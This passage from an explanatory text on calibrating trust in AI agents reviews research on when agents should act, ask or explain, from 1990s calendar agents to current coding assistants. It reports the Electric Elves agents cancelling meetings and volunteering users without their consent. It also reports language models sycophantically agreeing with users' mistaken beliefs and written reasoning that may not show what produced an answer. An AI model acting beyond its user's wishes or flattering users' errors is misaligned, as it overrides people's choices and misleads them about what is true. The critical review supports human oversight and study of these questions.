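For example, suppose a calendar agent saves its user 4 minutes whenever it answers an invitation correctly. If it wrongly accepts one, she spends 6 minutes withdrawing. If it wrongly declines one, she spends 36 minutes apologising and rearranging. The confidence threshold is 6 ÷ (6 + 4), or 0.6, for accepting and 36 ÷ (36 + 4), or 0.9, for declining. At a confidence of 0.8, accepting saves her 2 minutes on average, while declining loses her 4.

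The right threshold for acting can change during the day. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold should rise. It should fall when she is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm. A user who sets the threshold once, as in the MIT design, can't allow for these changes.

### When the agent should ask

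Horvitz added a third option, asking the user what she wants. A needless question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but asking before a wanted action wastes some of her time. The agent therefore needs two thresholds for how likely she is to want the action. It should ask when the likelihood falls between them and act when it is above the higher one.

The calendar example shows how much depends on the time a question takes from the user. Suppose she always answers correctly, and a question takes 1 minute of her time, or 3 minutes when she is busy.

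| Action and cost of a question | Ask above | Act above |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accept, 1 minute | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Decline, 1 minute | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Accept, 3 minutes | Never | 0.60 |
| Decline, 3 minutes | 0.75 | 0.92 |

When questions take little of her time, the agent should ask over a wide range of confidence levels and act alone only when it is very sure. When they take a lot, it shouldn't ask about acceptances at all, because the question would waste more of her time than the occasional mistake. These figures assume that she reads the question. If she says yes to everything, she gets the same mistakes as if the agent had acted alone, and also loses the time she spent answering.

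LookOut, Horvitz's prototype at Microsoft, ran on top of Outlook, the company's mail and calendar program, and applied the idea to scheduling from email. A classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It was trained on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that didn't. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit. If it couldn't identify a day and time, it might show the relevant week instead of guessing. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

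He also found that people needed time to read a message before they would accept help. The delay they preferred increased slowly with length for short messages, then steeply, and levelled off for long ones. LookOut adjusted its wait to match. But he did not report whether people worked faster with LookOut or trusted it more appropriately.

His rule gives the right place for a threshold, which Maes and Kozierok left to the user's judgement, but it requires a probability that matches how often the agent is right. An agent that reports 0.9 but is right only 70% of the time would wrongly decline invitations in the example. A score like Maes and Kozierok's, based on similar cases, isn't guaranteed to be accurate in this way. Language models have the same problem, since their stated confidence is often too high.

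### An adviser and a stand-in

CAP, the calendar agent from Carnegie Mellon, stayed below the do-it threshold. It suggested details such as a meeting's length, place and day, and the user decided. *Experience with a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell et al., 1994) draws on about five user-years of use, during which the program learned several thousand rules about its users' preferences. When a suggestion was wrong, the user only had to correct it. But the user still had to look at every suggestion, which helps explain why CAP's builders could not show that it saved users much work.

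*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) described a system that went much further. It ran day and night at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute from June 2000. Nine members of a research group each had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday tracked its user's location through calendars, computer activity and a GPS receiver attached to a handheld organiser. If the user was going to be late for a meeting, Friday could postpone it and tell the other attendees' agents. It could also volunteer its user to give a talk, or order lunch by faxing a restaurant.

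Friday's builders began with a method like CAP's. Friday asked its user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned two decision trees (sets of branching rules), one to predict the right action and the other to predict whether the user would want to be asked. The method seemed to respect what users wanted, and early tests went well.

The trouble started when users didn't reply. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, recount that Friday would wait indefinitely for an answer while the other people sat in the meeting room. The builders therefore gave users five minutes, after which Friday followed its own rule. This worked better at first, but led to some embarrassing failures once the system was running all the time:

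- Milind Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- David Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- One agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

In the cancelled research meeting and the unwanted presentation, the agent was right to leave the decision to a person. But when the time limit expired, the decision went back to the agent, which was no better qualified to make it than before. The agent treated silence as permission, although a user who doesn't answer may be driving or may not have seen the message. LookOut instead withdrew its offer if the user ignored it. That is reasonable for one person's calendar, but in a group, doing nothing can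 waste everyone's time.

The 50 postponements had a different cause. Each one followed a rule the agent had learned correctly and added only five minutes, but nobody had told the agent to consider how a long series of delays would affect the other people. A threshold applied to one action at a time wouldn't have prevented them either.

### Passing control back and forth

The builders solved this by having Friday plan a sequence of steps in advance, which Scerri and colleagues called a transfer-of-control strategy. An agent can ask its user, wait, postpone the meeting to give her more time, ask again, and decide for itself only as a last resort. To compare strategies, they weighed how good a decision each party would probably make, how likely they were to get an answer, the growing harm from waiting, and the disruption from rearranging things.

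A simplified example shows why postponing a meeting can be worthwhile. Suppose a decision by the user is worth 10 points. A decision by the agent is worth 2 points for a routine meeting, but −20 for a meeting with the director, where a wrong cancellation would be serious. The user has a 60% chance of answering within five minutes, and waiting that long subtracts 1 point. Postponing the meeting subtracts another 3 points and gives her a 75% chance of answering if she hasn't already.

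| Strategy | Routine meeting | Meeting with the director |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent decides at once | 2.0 | −20.0 |
| Ask, then agent decides | 5.8 | −3.0 |
| Ask, postpone, ask again, then agent decides | 7.0 | 4.8 |

The five-minute limit in the first version of Friday corresponds to the second row. It looks acceptable for the routine meeting, and a builder who tested it only on such meetings might not see the problem. For the meeting with the director, postponing makes a bad strategy decent because the agent is much less likely to have to decide.

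The new Friday used Markov decision processes, a mathematical method for planning a series of actions when their results are uncertain. Chalupsky and colleagues describe one such plan. If the user hasn't arrived five minutes before a meeting, Friday asks her what to do. At the starting time it keeps waiting. If she still hasn't arrived five minutes later, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without asking.

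Such planning can make an agent's independence harder to predict. In experiments, Scerri and colleagues found that an agent might decide more by itself when rearranging caused very little or very great disruption, and less when the disruption was moderate. Regardless of this, some users wanted firmer guarantees, so the builders let them set constraints that the planning could not override, such as forbidding a particular action or requiring the agent to ask them in certain circumstances. A ban on cancelling meetings with the director would have prevented the first failure without anyone estimating a probability.

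The system monitored 1,128 meetings, of which 285 were rescheduled, 230 automatically and 55 by hand. It also ran eight auctions to choose a speaker and settled six without human help. Chalupsky and colleagues reported that group members now sent few emails to say they were running late and spent less time waiting for one another.

These results show that a group of people can let agents make many small decisions for months, but not that the decisions were good, because a needless postponement counts as automatic rescheduling just as a useful one does. The users included the people who had built the agents, so they understood the system and could repair it. They found the flaws through everyday use, since each failure was visible to colleagues who complained or waited in an empty room.

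### What people allow current agents to do

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. It can ask before each potentially risky action, or the user can permit certain kinds of action in advance or let it work without asking at all. Like the MIT thresholds, these permissions depend on the kind of action, but they don't use a confidence score that the user can compare with the agent's record.

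Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports how people use these choices. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work between one user message and the next.

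On the favourable reading, these people have learned when to step in. They now watch the work and stop it when it goes wrong, instead of approving every command. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If users step in less because the agent has improved, their reliance is following its ability, as calibration requires. Programmers are also well placed to let the agent do more, because they can test code and restore an earlier version.

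The figures have other possible explanations. People who found the agent useless probably stopped using it before their 750th session, so the experienced users may have been more willing to rely on it from the start. Experienced users may also give it longer and harder tasks, which need more interruptions. And users who have switched off approval can object only by interrupting, so some of the rise in interruptions may be objections they would previously have made by refusing a request.

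*Claude Code Auto Mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, also gives direct evidence that approval can become a habit. It reports that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic was concerned about approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, and introduced a mode in which a separate model decides which actions can go ahead. Anthropic makes the agent and benefits when people use it more freely, but the finding reflects poorly on its own earlier design.

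The 93% figure alone can't show whether people were careless. Suppose 5 of every 100 requests are for harmful actions. A careful user might refuse those 5 and 2 harmless ones, and so approve 93. A careless user who refuses 7 at random also approves 93, but stops only about one in fourteen harmful actions. The two users have the same approval rate but very different results, like Ana and Ben, who each accepted 80 answers.

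### Approving a plan

An agent can ask less often by showing its user a complete plan and getting her approval once. Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju tested this kind of arrangement in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025). The 248 participants used a language-model agent for six everyday tasks of varying risk, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The researchers varied whether people took part in the planning, the execution, or both.

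The agent could work well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where needed. But people easily misplaced their trust in plans that only seemed plausible. This differs from approval fatigue, because someone can read a plan carefully and still approve a bad one. "Find the cheapest direct flight, then pay with the saved card" is a sensible plan, but the user cannot tell from it that the agent will search the wrong date or that the saved card has expired. The user can catch such mistakes only when the agent fills in the details.

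Approving a plan therefore shows at most that the user trusts the plan, and the agent should not treat it as permission for every step. By Horvitz's reasoning, a wrong action does little harm while the agent is searching for flights but much more when it pays, so a second question just before payment is worth more than several earlier ones. The user is also more likely to read that question after answering one than after answering twenty.

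The evidence for the favourable reading is strongest for experienced programmers, who watch the agent and can undo much of what it does. It is much weaker for people who click through individual requests, and it gives little reason to extend that reading to payments or messages, where someone watching may notice a mistake too late. Usage records can't settle the question for any of these groups, because they show what people approved but seldom whether they should have approved it.

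An employer could test this by occasionally inserting a harmless but plainly wrong request among the real ones and counting how many people refuse it. Airport security does something similar, adding images of weapons to luggage X-rays to check whether screeners are paying attention. Users would also learn immediately when they had approved something they shouldn't have, which rarely happens with ordinary requests.

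## Showing the user what the agent knows and does

A user who approves a plan to find the cheapest flight can catch a wrong date only if the agent shows her which date it searched. In *Agent Roles in Human Teams*, Lewis, Sycara and Payne imagine a user asking an agent for an inexpensive flight to Athens that leaves on Tuesday. The agent returns an itinerary with a 14-hour overnight stop in Memphis, another stop in Warsaw and an arrival on Thursday. The user can't tell from the itinerary alone whether the agent misunderstood her or whether every sensible flight was very expensive.

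The agent could show her its actions, such as the airlines it searched and the dates it entered, and its evidence, such as the fares it found. It could also show its reasoning, perhaps that it put price ahead of travel time because she asked for something inexpensive, and how confident it is that this is the flight she wants. Researchers call all of this transparency, but the four kinds of information can correct different errors of trust.

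A record of the agent's actions helps prevent overtrust because the user can find mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden, such as a wrong date. A list of fares lets her judge a particular itinerary instead of the agent in general, which improves the resolution of her trust if she knows enough to read the list. The agent's reasoning can correct undertrust, since there may be a good reason for an itinerary that looks stupid. It can also make her trust more specific. If she sees that the agent always puts price first, she may trust it with her own trips but not her elderly father's. A confidence figure can help her choose which itineraries to check before she has checked any, but only if the agent is right more often when it is more confident.

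### The radar operators

*Calibrating trust to integrate intelligent agents into human teams* (Sycara, Lenox and Roberts, 1998) tested transparency with TANDEM, a simulation of the mental work done in the command centre of an American missile cruiser. An operator selects a target on a radar screen and decides whether it is an aircraft, a ship or a submarine, whether it is civilian or military, and whether it is peaceful or hostile. Each of these three decisions depends on five readings, at least three of which must agree. The operator then shoots or clears the target, and earns up to 100 points if everything was right.

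The readings are in menus, and each menu the operator opens replaces the last, so she has to remember up to five values while other targets wait. In the team version, the readings are spread across several people, who have to ask one another for them. Sycara and her colleagues gave operators a simulated agent to help gather the information. The most transparent presentation led to the best performance and the greatest reliance on the agent.

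Lewis and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Each operator worked alone, and the agent helped only with the first decision, between aircraft, ship and submarine. It presented its information in one of three ways:

- The "list" gave the readings and their values.
- The "table" sorted the values into categories.
- The "oracle" named the type of target and attached a certainty factor, a number for how sure it was.

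The agent's information contained several kinds of errors. Operators did best with the oracle, although the list and the table let them monitor the agent more precisely.

If the two accounts do describe one experiment, the "most transparent" presentation showed the oracle's confidence but hid the readings behind it. "Transparent" must then have meant that operators could easily take in the agent's conclusion, not that they could inspect how the agent reached it.

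Good performance and high reliance together also don't show that the operators' trust was calibrated. Suppose an agent identifies 90 of 100 targets correctly, and an operator working alone identifies 75. With one display, she accepts 60% of the agent's answers at random, works out the rest herself and gets 84 targets right. With another, she accepts 95% and gets about 89 right. She relies on the agent more and gets better results with the second display, but she can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones with either. If the agent were right only half the time and she accepted the same shares of its answers, she would get 60 targets right with the first display and about 51 with the second.

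Another result suggests that the oracle helped partly by saving effort. Operators who used it also did better at deciding whether targets were civilian or military, a decision the agent played no part in. Having fewer numbers to remember might explain that improvement, but more accurate trust in the agent wouldn't. Lewis and colleagues plotted accuracy separately for targets with and without errors in the data, but they drew no conclusion about whether operators recognised the errors.

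Bobko, Hirshfield and Eloy later studied transparency and reliability in teams of people and agents. They report that people trusted an agent more when it was more reliable, and that their results support the idea that transparency produces calibrated trust. Greater transparency also lowered people's workload. The study is better evidence of calibration than the TANDEM result, though it doesn't show that people could tell which of an agent's answers were wrong.

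Hiding the agent's work caused more trouble in a slower task. Lewis and colleagues had teams of three "commanders" plan routes across a map to a shared meeting point in 15-minute sessions. One agent was a black box that planned the whole route. Another found the best route within a corridor the commander had drawn. A third only criticised routes that commanders drew by hand.

The two planning agents led to more efficient routes than the critic did. But having to steer the black box indirectly often frustrated its users, and many wished they could just draw the route. Teams whose agent worked within their corridors were better at agreeing which forces to bring and at keeping their routes apart. These commanders had to understand their routes well enough to change them when a colleague objected, whereas a radar operator needs only an answer about each target before moving to the next.

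### What CALO's test users wanted

In *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) interviewed test users of CALO, a complex assistant that adapted to its user, about what affected their trust in it. They identified eight themes and concluded that an agent able to explain itself could deal with most of the users' concerns.

Designers can learn from interviews like these what people want to ask an agent, but the interviews are weaker evidence of how the answers would affect people's trust. Test users know that the program is unfinished, and some of their distrust probably concerns faults that a finished product wouldn't have. A user may also report more trust after an explanation eases a worry, whether the explanation shows that the agent was right or merely sounds good.

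By this standard, Dzindolet's explanations of an aid's errors would have counted as a success even when the aid didn't deserve the extra trust. A better test would be to explain both right and wrong actions by an agent, and check that trust rose only for the right ones.

### Confidence in the case at hand

The TANDEM oracle attached a certainty to each target. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested what users gain from seeing such a figure, beyond knowing how reliable an aid is on average. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a neural-network aid to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others saw its continually updated confidence and how that confidence had changed over time.

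Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to icing when it wasn't working. That last result is the most important, because pilots who only trusted the aid more would have had no extra reason to change their minds. The pilots were experts, though, and could soon see from the aircraft whether a response had worked.

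An earlier experiment had found a drawback to showing users the agent's confidence. Salvador and Sundstrom (1994), in *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making*, trained people to diagnose faults in a network, then had them accept or reject diagnoses from an agent that stated its confidence as a probability. Before deciding, they could look up information about the network's performance. The higher the agent's stated confidence, the less information they looked up and the more likely they were to accept its diagnosis, even when it was wrong.

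This isn't necessarily a mistake. If the agent's figures are accurate, 10 of every 100 diagnoses it makes with 90% confidence are wrong, and a user who accepts 90 of the 100 at random lets 9 wrong ones through. Of 100 made with 60% confidence, 40 are wrong, and if she accepts 60 of the 100 she lets 24 wrong ones through. Any one wrong diagnosis is more likely to get past her when the agent is confident, but far fewer get past her in total, so it makes sense for her to spend less time checking. But if the agent claims 90% confidence and is right only 60% of the time, she lets 36 wrong diagnoses through while checking less carefully.

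With a language model, designers also have to decide what a measure of confidence should refer to, since one answer may contain a dozen claims. For *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. Another saw a single figure for the whole answer, drawn as a bar. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own figure. The fourth saw each word shaded red, with darker shades for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability. Everyone could search the web or follow links.

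Shading the words made people agree with the model more. The bar and the diagram didn't, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also checked the web less, apparently because they used the model's own figures to judge its claims instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The shading may have misled people about the model's uncertainty. A word's probability measures how predictable the word was, not whether the claim is true. A model may split its probability between "severe" and "serious" without being uncertain about the disease, then give a high probability to the wrong drug name. Someone who sees no red on the drug's name may assume the name is correct.

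The groups differed in the source of the uncertainty figures as well as the level of detail. For the bar and the diagram, the researchers asked the model to state its uncertainty, while for the shading they used its word probabilities. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this by arguing that real systems differ in the same way. They also didn't try to select answers with good uncertainty figures. Their results therefore don't contradict Steyvers and colleagues' estimate that people judge answers better when the wording matches the model's confidence. But they suggest that a designer can't expect much from just displaying whatever figures the model provides.

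### Explanations and sources

Assistants usually explain their answers whether or not the user asks. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how these explanations, and links to sources, affect whether people accept the answers. Each of 308 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Half the responses included an explanation and half included sources, in every combination. The participants never learned whether Theta had been right.

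| Response included | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People's accuracy | Accuracy if Theta were 90% right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two, and the final one assumes that people would accept a better assistant's answers at the same rates. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer looked more plausible to most people. As a result, people who saw only an answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones.

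Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. With an assistant as poor as Theta, people would do best with sources alone. With one that was right 90% of the time, they would do better with explanations alone than with sources alone, and best with both. They would accept more of its wrong answers than with sources alone, but wrong answers would be rare. If an agent is good enough, a display can improve results just by making people more likely to accept the agent's answers, and this could have happened with the TANDEM oracle.

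The sources helped, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time when they opened a link and 24.2% when they had links but didn't open any. Some of that gap may exist because careful people open more links. Even after looking at a source, people went along with 63% of the wrong answers.

All the links in this experiment were real, and the pages behind them were mostly accurate. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. Citations raised trust even when they were random. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a preregistered experiment on a sample representative of the US population, found that links also raised trust when they were wrong or invented by the model. Readers who never open a link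 know only that there may be evidence for the answer.

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, trust was lower when people checked the citations. Checking may have exposed bad citations, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it. Either way, a maker that wants users to trust its assistant has an incentive to add citations but little incentive to get people to check them.

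Explanations can expose an error when the user can check them. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, and simple arithmetic puts the share at roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance and concerned only three questions, which may have been easier in other ways.

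An agent could also give the case against its own answer. Palod and colleagues showed some participants an argument that the model's answer was right, and showed others arguments on both sides. Their figures imply that people who saw only the favourable argument accepted 75% of the right answers and about 58% of the wrong ones. Those who saw both sides accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones, and those who saw no argument accepted 61% and 53%. The difference between the one-sided and two-sided groups on wrong answers amounts to only about eleven judgments.

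Arguments on both sides helped most when people didn't think they could solve the problem themselves. People familiar with the problem benefited more from the model's reasoning or a summary of it. That seems plausible, since people who know the subject can check the steps, and others can at least learn that there is a case against the answer.

### Reasoning that may not have produced the answer

In Palod and colleagues' study, DeepSeek R1 produced the answers, but a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments, so they could not show how R1 had reached its answers. People who read the favourable arguments still accepted more answers.

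Users often assume that an assistant's explanation describes how it arrived at its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its responses at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Three others, all of whom knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this. One of them said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

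Maes and Kozierok's calendar agent could do better by showing its user the stored invitations behind a suggestion. If it suggested declining a Friday meeting, for example, she might see that all five invitations it used dated from before she changed jobs. She would then know why the agent was wrong and which other suggestions to doubt. Removing the refusals among the five could also change the suggestion. She would see the cases the agent actually used, though not the weights that determined which invitations counted as similar.

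A language model's written reasoning comes with no such guarantee. The model produces text one piece at a time, computing each piece from everything before it, so an explanation written after an answer can't have produced that answer. Reasoning written before the answer can affect it, but may leave out whatever decided it. Palod and colleagues cite research in which models reached correct answers even though their intermediate text didn't need to make sense to a reader. They also note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the reasoning, so users may not see the full text. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

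This matters less when the user can check the explanation. The population figures were a reason to reject Theta's answer about Brazil, however Theta had arrived at it. But to predict what the agent will do next time, she also needs to know what actually drives it. Suppose an assistant recommends a hotel and explains that it is quiet and close to the station. Both claims may be true, and she can check them. If training has biased the assistant towards one hotel chain, however, checking those claims won't reveal the bias, and on her next trip the assistant could recommend the same chain and give different reasons that are also true.

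People also read reasoning less critically when they like its conclusion. In an experiment reported in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning that contained deliberate errors. Whether they agreed with the model's conclusion was the strongest influence on how much they trusted it, and those who agreed were less likely to notice the errors. This is a correlation, and some participants may have agreed because they missed the errors. But it suggests that a traveller who already likes a hotel is unlikely to look closely at the reasons given for choosing it.

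A record of the assistant's actions avoids part of this problem because the model doesn't have to write it. When an assistant searches for hotels, ordinary software can log every page the assistant opens. A user who opens the log and sees that the assistant looked at only one chain's website learns something that the stated reasons left out.

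## Human-like presentation and friendly manner

Most users form an opinion of an assistant from its name, its voice and whether it seems friendly, long before they open a log of the pages it visited. Agent researchers disagreed over whether giving a program a face, like that of Erickson's electronic secretary, would help people judge it.

Milewski and Lewis saw some promise in human-like presentation and suggested that faces and voices could convey competence and understanding. Norman was more worried, and pointed out in *How Might People Interact with Agents* that when a program recognises spoken words, people assume it understands the language, which is much harder. He argued that if it also has a face with suitable expressions, they will expect human intelligence. Some critics considered a human figure immoral because it implied abilities the program didn't have. Norman saw no moral problem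 unless there was deception, but he advised makers to offer an alternative to users who didn't want the figure.

Both sides thought a face raises people's expectations. Higher expectations improve calibration only if the agent can meet them, and a maker can put the same face on a good program or a bad one. A face could be useful if it changed with the agent's performance, for example by frowning when the agent was unsure. If the face always smiles, users can't use it to judge whether the agent searched the right dates.

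### Social responses to plain computers

People also react socially to computers that have no face. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University ran a series of experiments on this in the 1990s. According to *Driving With Agents*, they concluded that people "mindlessly" apply to computers the social rules they use with one another.

Bickmore and Cassell's *Relational Agents* describes several of the findings. People liked a computer more when it flattered them. They rated agents that used humour as more competent, likeable and cooperative. They preferred agents whose personality, outgoing or reserved, matched their own, even when the agent expressed it only in text. In a study by Youngme Moon, a text-based computer gradually revealed more about itself. People told it more intimate things in return and became more likely to buy a product from it.

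A joke is poor evidence that an agent can do its job, so the higher ratings for competence had little to do with ability. But people don't always rely most on the agent they rate most highly. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment in which Nass and a colleague showed students the opinions of fictional participants beside an animated figure, beside a stick figure or in a plain text box. Students rated the animated figure the most trustworthy and competent, yet they went along most often with the opinions in the text box.

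### Rea's small talk

Bickmore and Cassell, who worked at the MIT Media Laboratory, wanted an agent that would actively win people's trust. Their character Rea, short for "real estate agent", was a life-sized woman on a large screen who interviewed people looking for a flat. The program kept a running estimate of how close Rea was to the user, and she could raise a topic only when they were close enough for it. Money was a sensitive topic, so Rea might first remark that Boston had become more expensive before asking what the user could afford.

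The program modeled closeness crudely. For much of the small talk, it moved on after any reply, regardless of what the user said.

Rea was tested in 2001 on 18 people, mostly students. A hidden experimenter operated Rea from a script so that the test wouldn't depend on speech recognition. One group heard small talk mixed in with Rea's questions about housing, and the other heard only the questions. Everyone saw two virtual flats and then filled in a questionnaire that included a standard trust scale.

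Bickmore and Cassell expected small talk to raise trust in general. It made essentially no difference to introverts. Extroverts trusted Rea more when it made small talk, but only as much as introverts did without it. The evidence is weak, because dividing 18 people by script and personality leaves four or five in each group on average.

The researchers also measured whether small talk made people willing to pay more. Rea offered the second flat at 50% above what the person had said they could afford, and described the price as negotiable. Someone who could afford $1,000 a month would hear a price of $1,500. If they then wrote on the questionnaire that they would pay $1,200, they had moved 40% of the way to Rea's price. Small talk had no significant effect on this percentage.

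Small talk between people can carry information about ability. Bickmore and Cassell note that a professional may use it to mention problems she has solved before. But Rea's small talk included complaints about its microphone and synthetic voice, and the versions with and without small talk showed the same flats. Yet *Negotiated Collusion* reports that small talk also changed some users' opinion of Rea's knowledge. It therefore affected users' trust without giving them any better reason for it. The extroverts who heard only questions may have trusted Rea too little, in which case the extra trust that came with small talk was an improvement. But the same remarks could also have increased their trust in an agent that lied about the rent.

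In an article on outward signs of trustworthiness, Cassell and Bickmore knowingly left open the question of how to make technology that deserves trust. They wrote that only designers' own morals could guide them in this, and addressed their advice to people who had already built something that worked as promised.

### Trust that falls more slowly

Rea's users met it only once, whereas participants in *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) repeatedly received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human as the advice gradually became less reliable. Across three experiments, trust held up better when the adviser was more human-like, and this difference grew with uncertainty. The differences between advisers largely disappeared when they also tried to repair trust as a person might.

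This effect, which the researchers called "trust resilience", was less of an advantage than the name suggests, because the advice was getting worse and people should have been losing trust. If an agent's accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, one user might lower her estimate to 60%, while another, who has grown fond of the avatar, lowers hers only to 85%. The second user's trust is more resilient, so she will accept more bad advice.

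One possible reason for the effect is that people expect humans to make mistakes and forgive them more easily than they forgive machines. Forgiveness helps a user when the fault is brief, like a pump fault in the dairy that lasted one run, because she doesn't give up a good agent over a single error. But an avatar that looks the same throughout doesn't help her tell a brief fault from a lasting decline.

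The effect may also be less dependable than it first appeared. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, tried to replicate it with 60 people who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. Each person got advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and the accuracy of the advice fell in stages from 100% to zero. Trust declined differently across the agents, but the researchers found little evidence of resilience in any of them.

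### A voice that carries information

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, tested whether a human-like cue helps because it seems human or because it is informative. Students identified the type and heading of ships in a simulated periscope, with advice from a program called SAM that was right half the time. SAM appeared either as a humanoid robot or as a camera lens, and spoke in one of three ways:

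- The monotone voice never varied.
- The "meaningless" voice rose and fell at random.
- The "meaningful" voice fell when SAM was right and rose on whichever part of its answer was wrong.

The students learned the correct answer after each ship. Carter and colleagues measured calibration with a statistic called *d′*, which is higher when people accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice:

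*d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)*

Here *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve. The average *d′* was 2.06 with the monotone voice, 2.16 with the meaningless one and 4.54 with the meaningful one. Someone who made both kinds of mistake equally often would score 2.06 by accepting about 85% of the right advice and 15% of the wrong advice, and 4.54 by accepting about 99% of the right advice and 1% of the wrong advice.

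The comparison between the two varied voices is the most useful part of the study. Students rated both as more human-like than the monotone, but only the meaningful voice helped them judge SAM's advice, because it indicated which advice was wrong.

The improvement is a best case because SAM's tone identified every error. The researchers had scripted both the errors and the tone, and had trained students to recognise the tone. A language model's wording can also express uncertainty, but the confidence it expresses is a much less accurate guide to its errors.

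The study is also weak evidence about how faces affect trust. SAM's appearance had no detectable effect on trust or calibration, but students who saw the robot rated SAM no more human-like than did students who saw the lens. Carter and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 25 earlier studies in which a human-like face accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust, whether researchers measured trust by questionnaire or by behaviour.

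An agent's manner may affect trust more than its appearance does. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments with simulated life-or-death decisions. The agents said at the start that they could be wrong, then gave random advice. People still often changed their minds when an agent disagreed with them. A human-like social manner raised their trust modestly, largely regardless of how human the agent's body looked.

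### Assistants that agree with their users

Rea's builders had to script every friendly remark, but current assistants produce such remarks in ordinary replies. They can sympathise with a user about her bad day and then book her train in the same fluent style. Norman's warning about speech recognition needs some revision because these assistants are far better with language than the programs he had in mind, but their fluent answers can still contain errors, such as the wrong train time.

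An assistant's agreement can mislead users more than its pleasant style can. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what its user believes, often at the expense of the truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models were given simple statements of people's mistaken beliefs, such as "I believe the answer is X". The models agreed with the mistake 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. Newer models may do better or worse.

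An assistant's agreement is useful evidence only if the assistant would probably have disagreed with a mistake. Consider a woman who is right 70% of the time before she asks, and an assistant that agrees with her 95% of the time when she is right. How much she learns from its agreement depends on how often it also agrees when she is wrong:

| Assistant agrees when she is wrong | Chance she is right if it agrees |
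|---:|---:|
| 10% | 96% |
| 46.6% | 83% |
| 63.7% | 78% |
| 95.1% | 70% |

In the last row, the assistant's agreement gives her no new evidence. If she treats it as a second opinion, she will become more confident for no reason.

People seem to trust sycophantic models more. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, one using hypothetical chats and the other live ones. People who had used a sycophantic model had more confidence in its ability and integrity, so agreement raised both expectations that Barber distinguished, competence and responsibility. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions, though the researchers did not measure whether they did.

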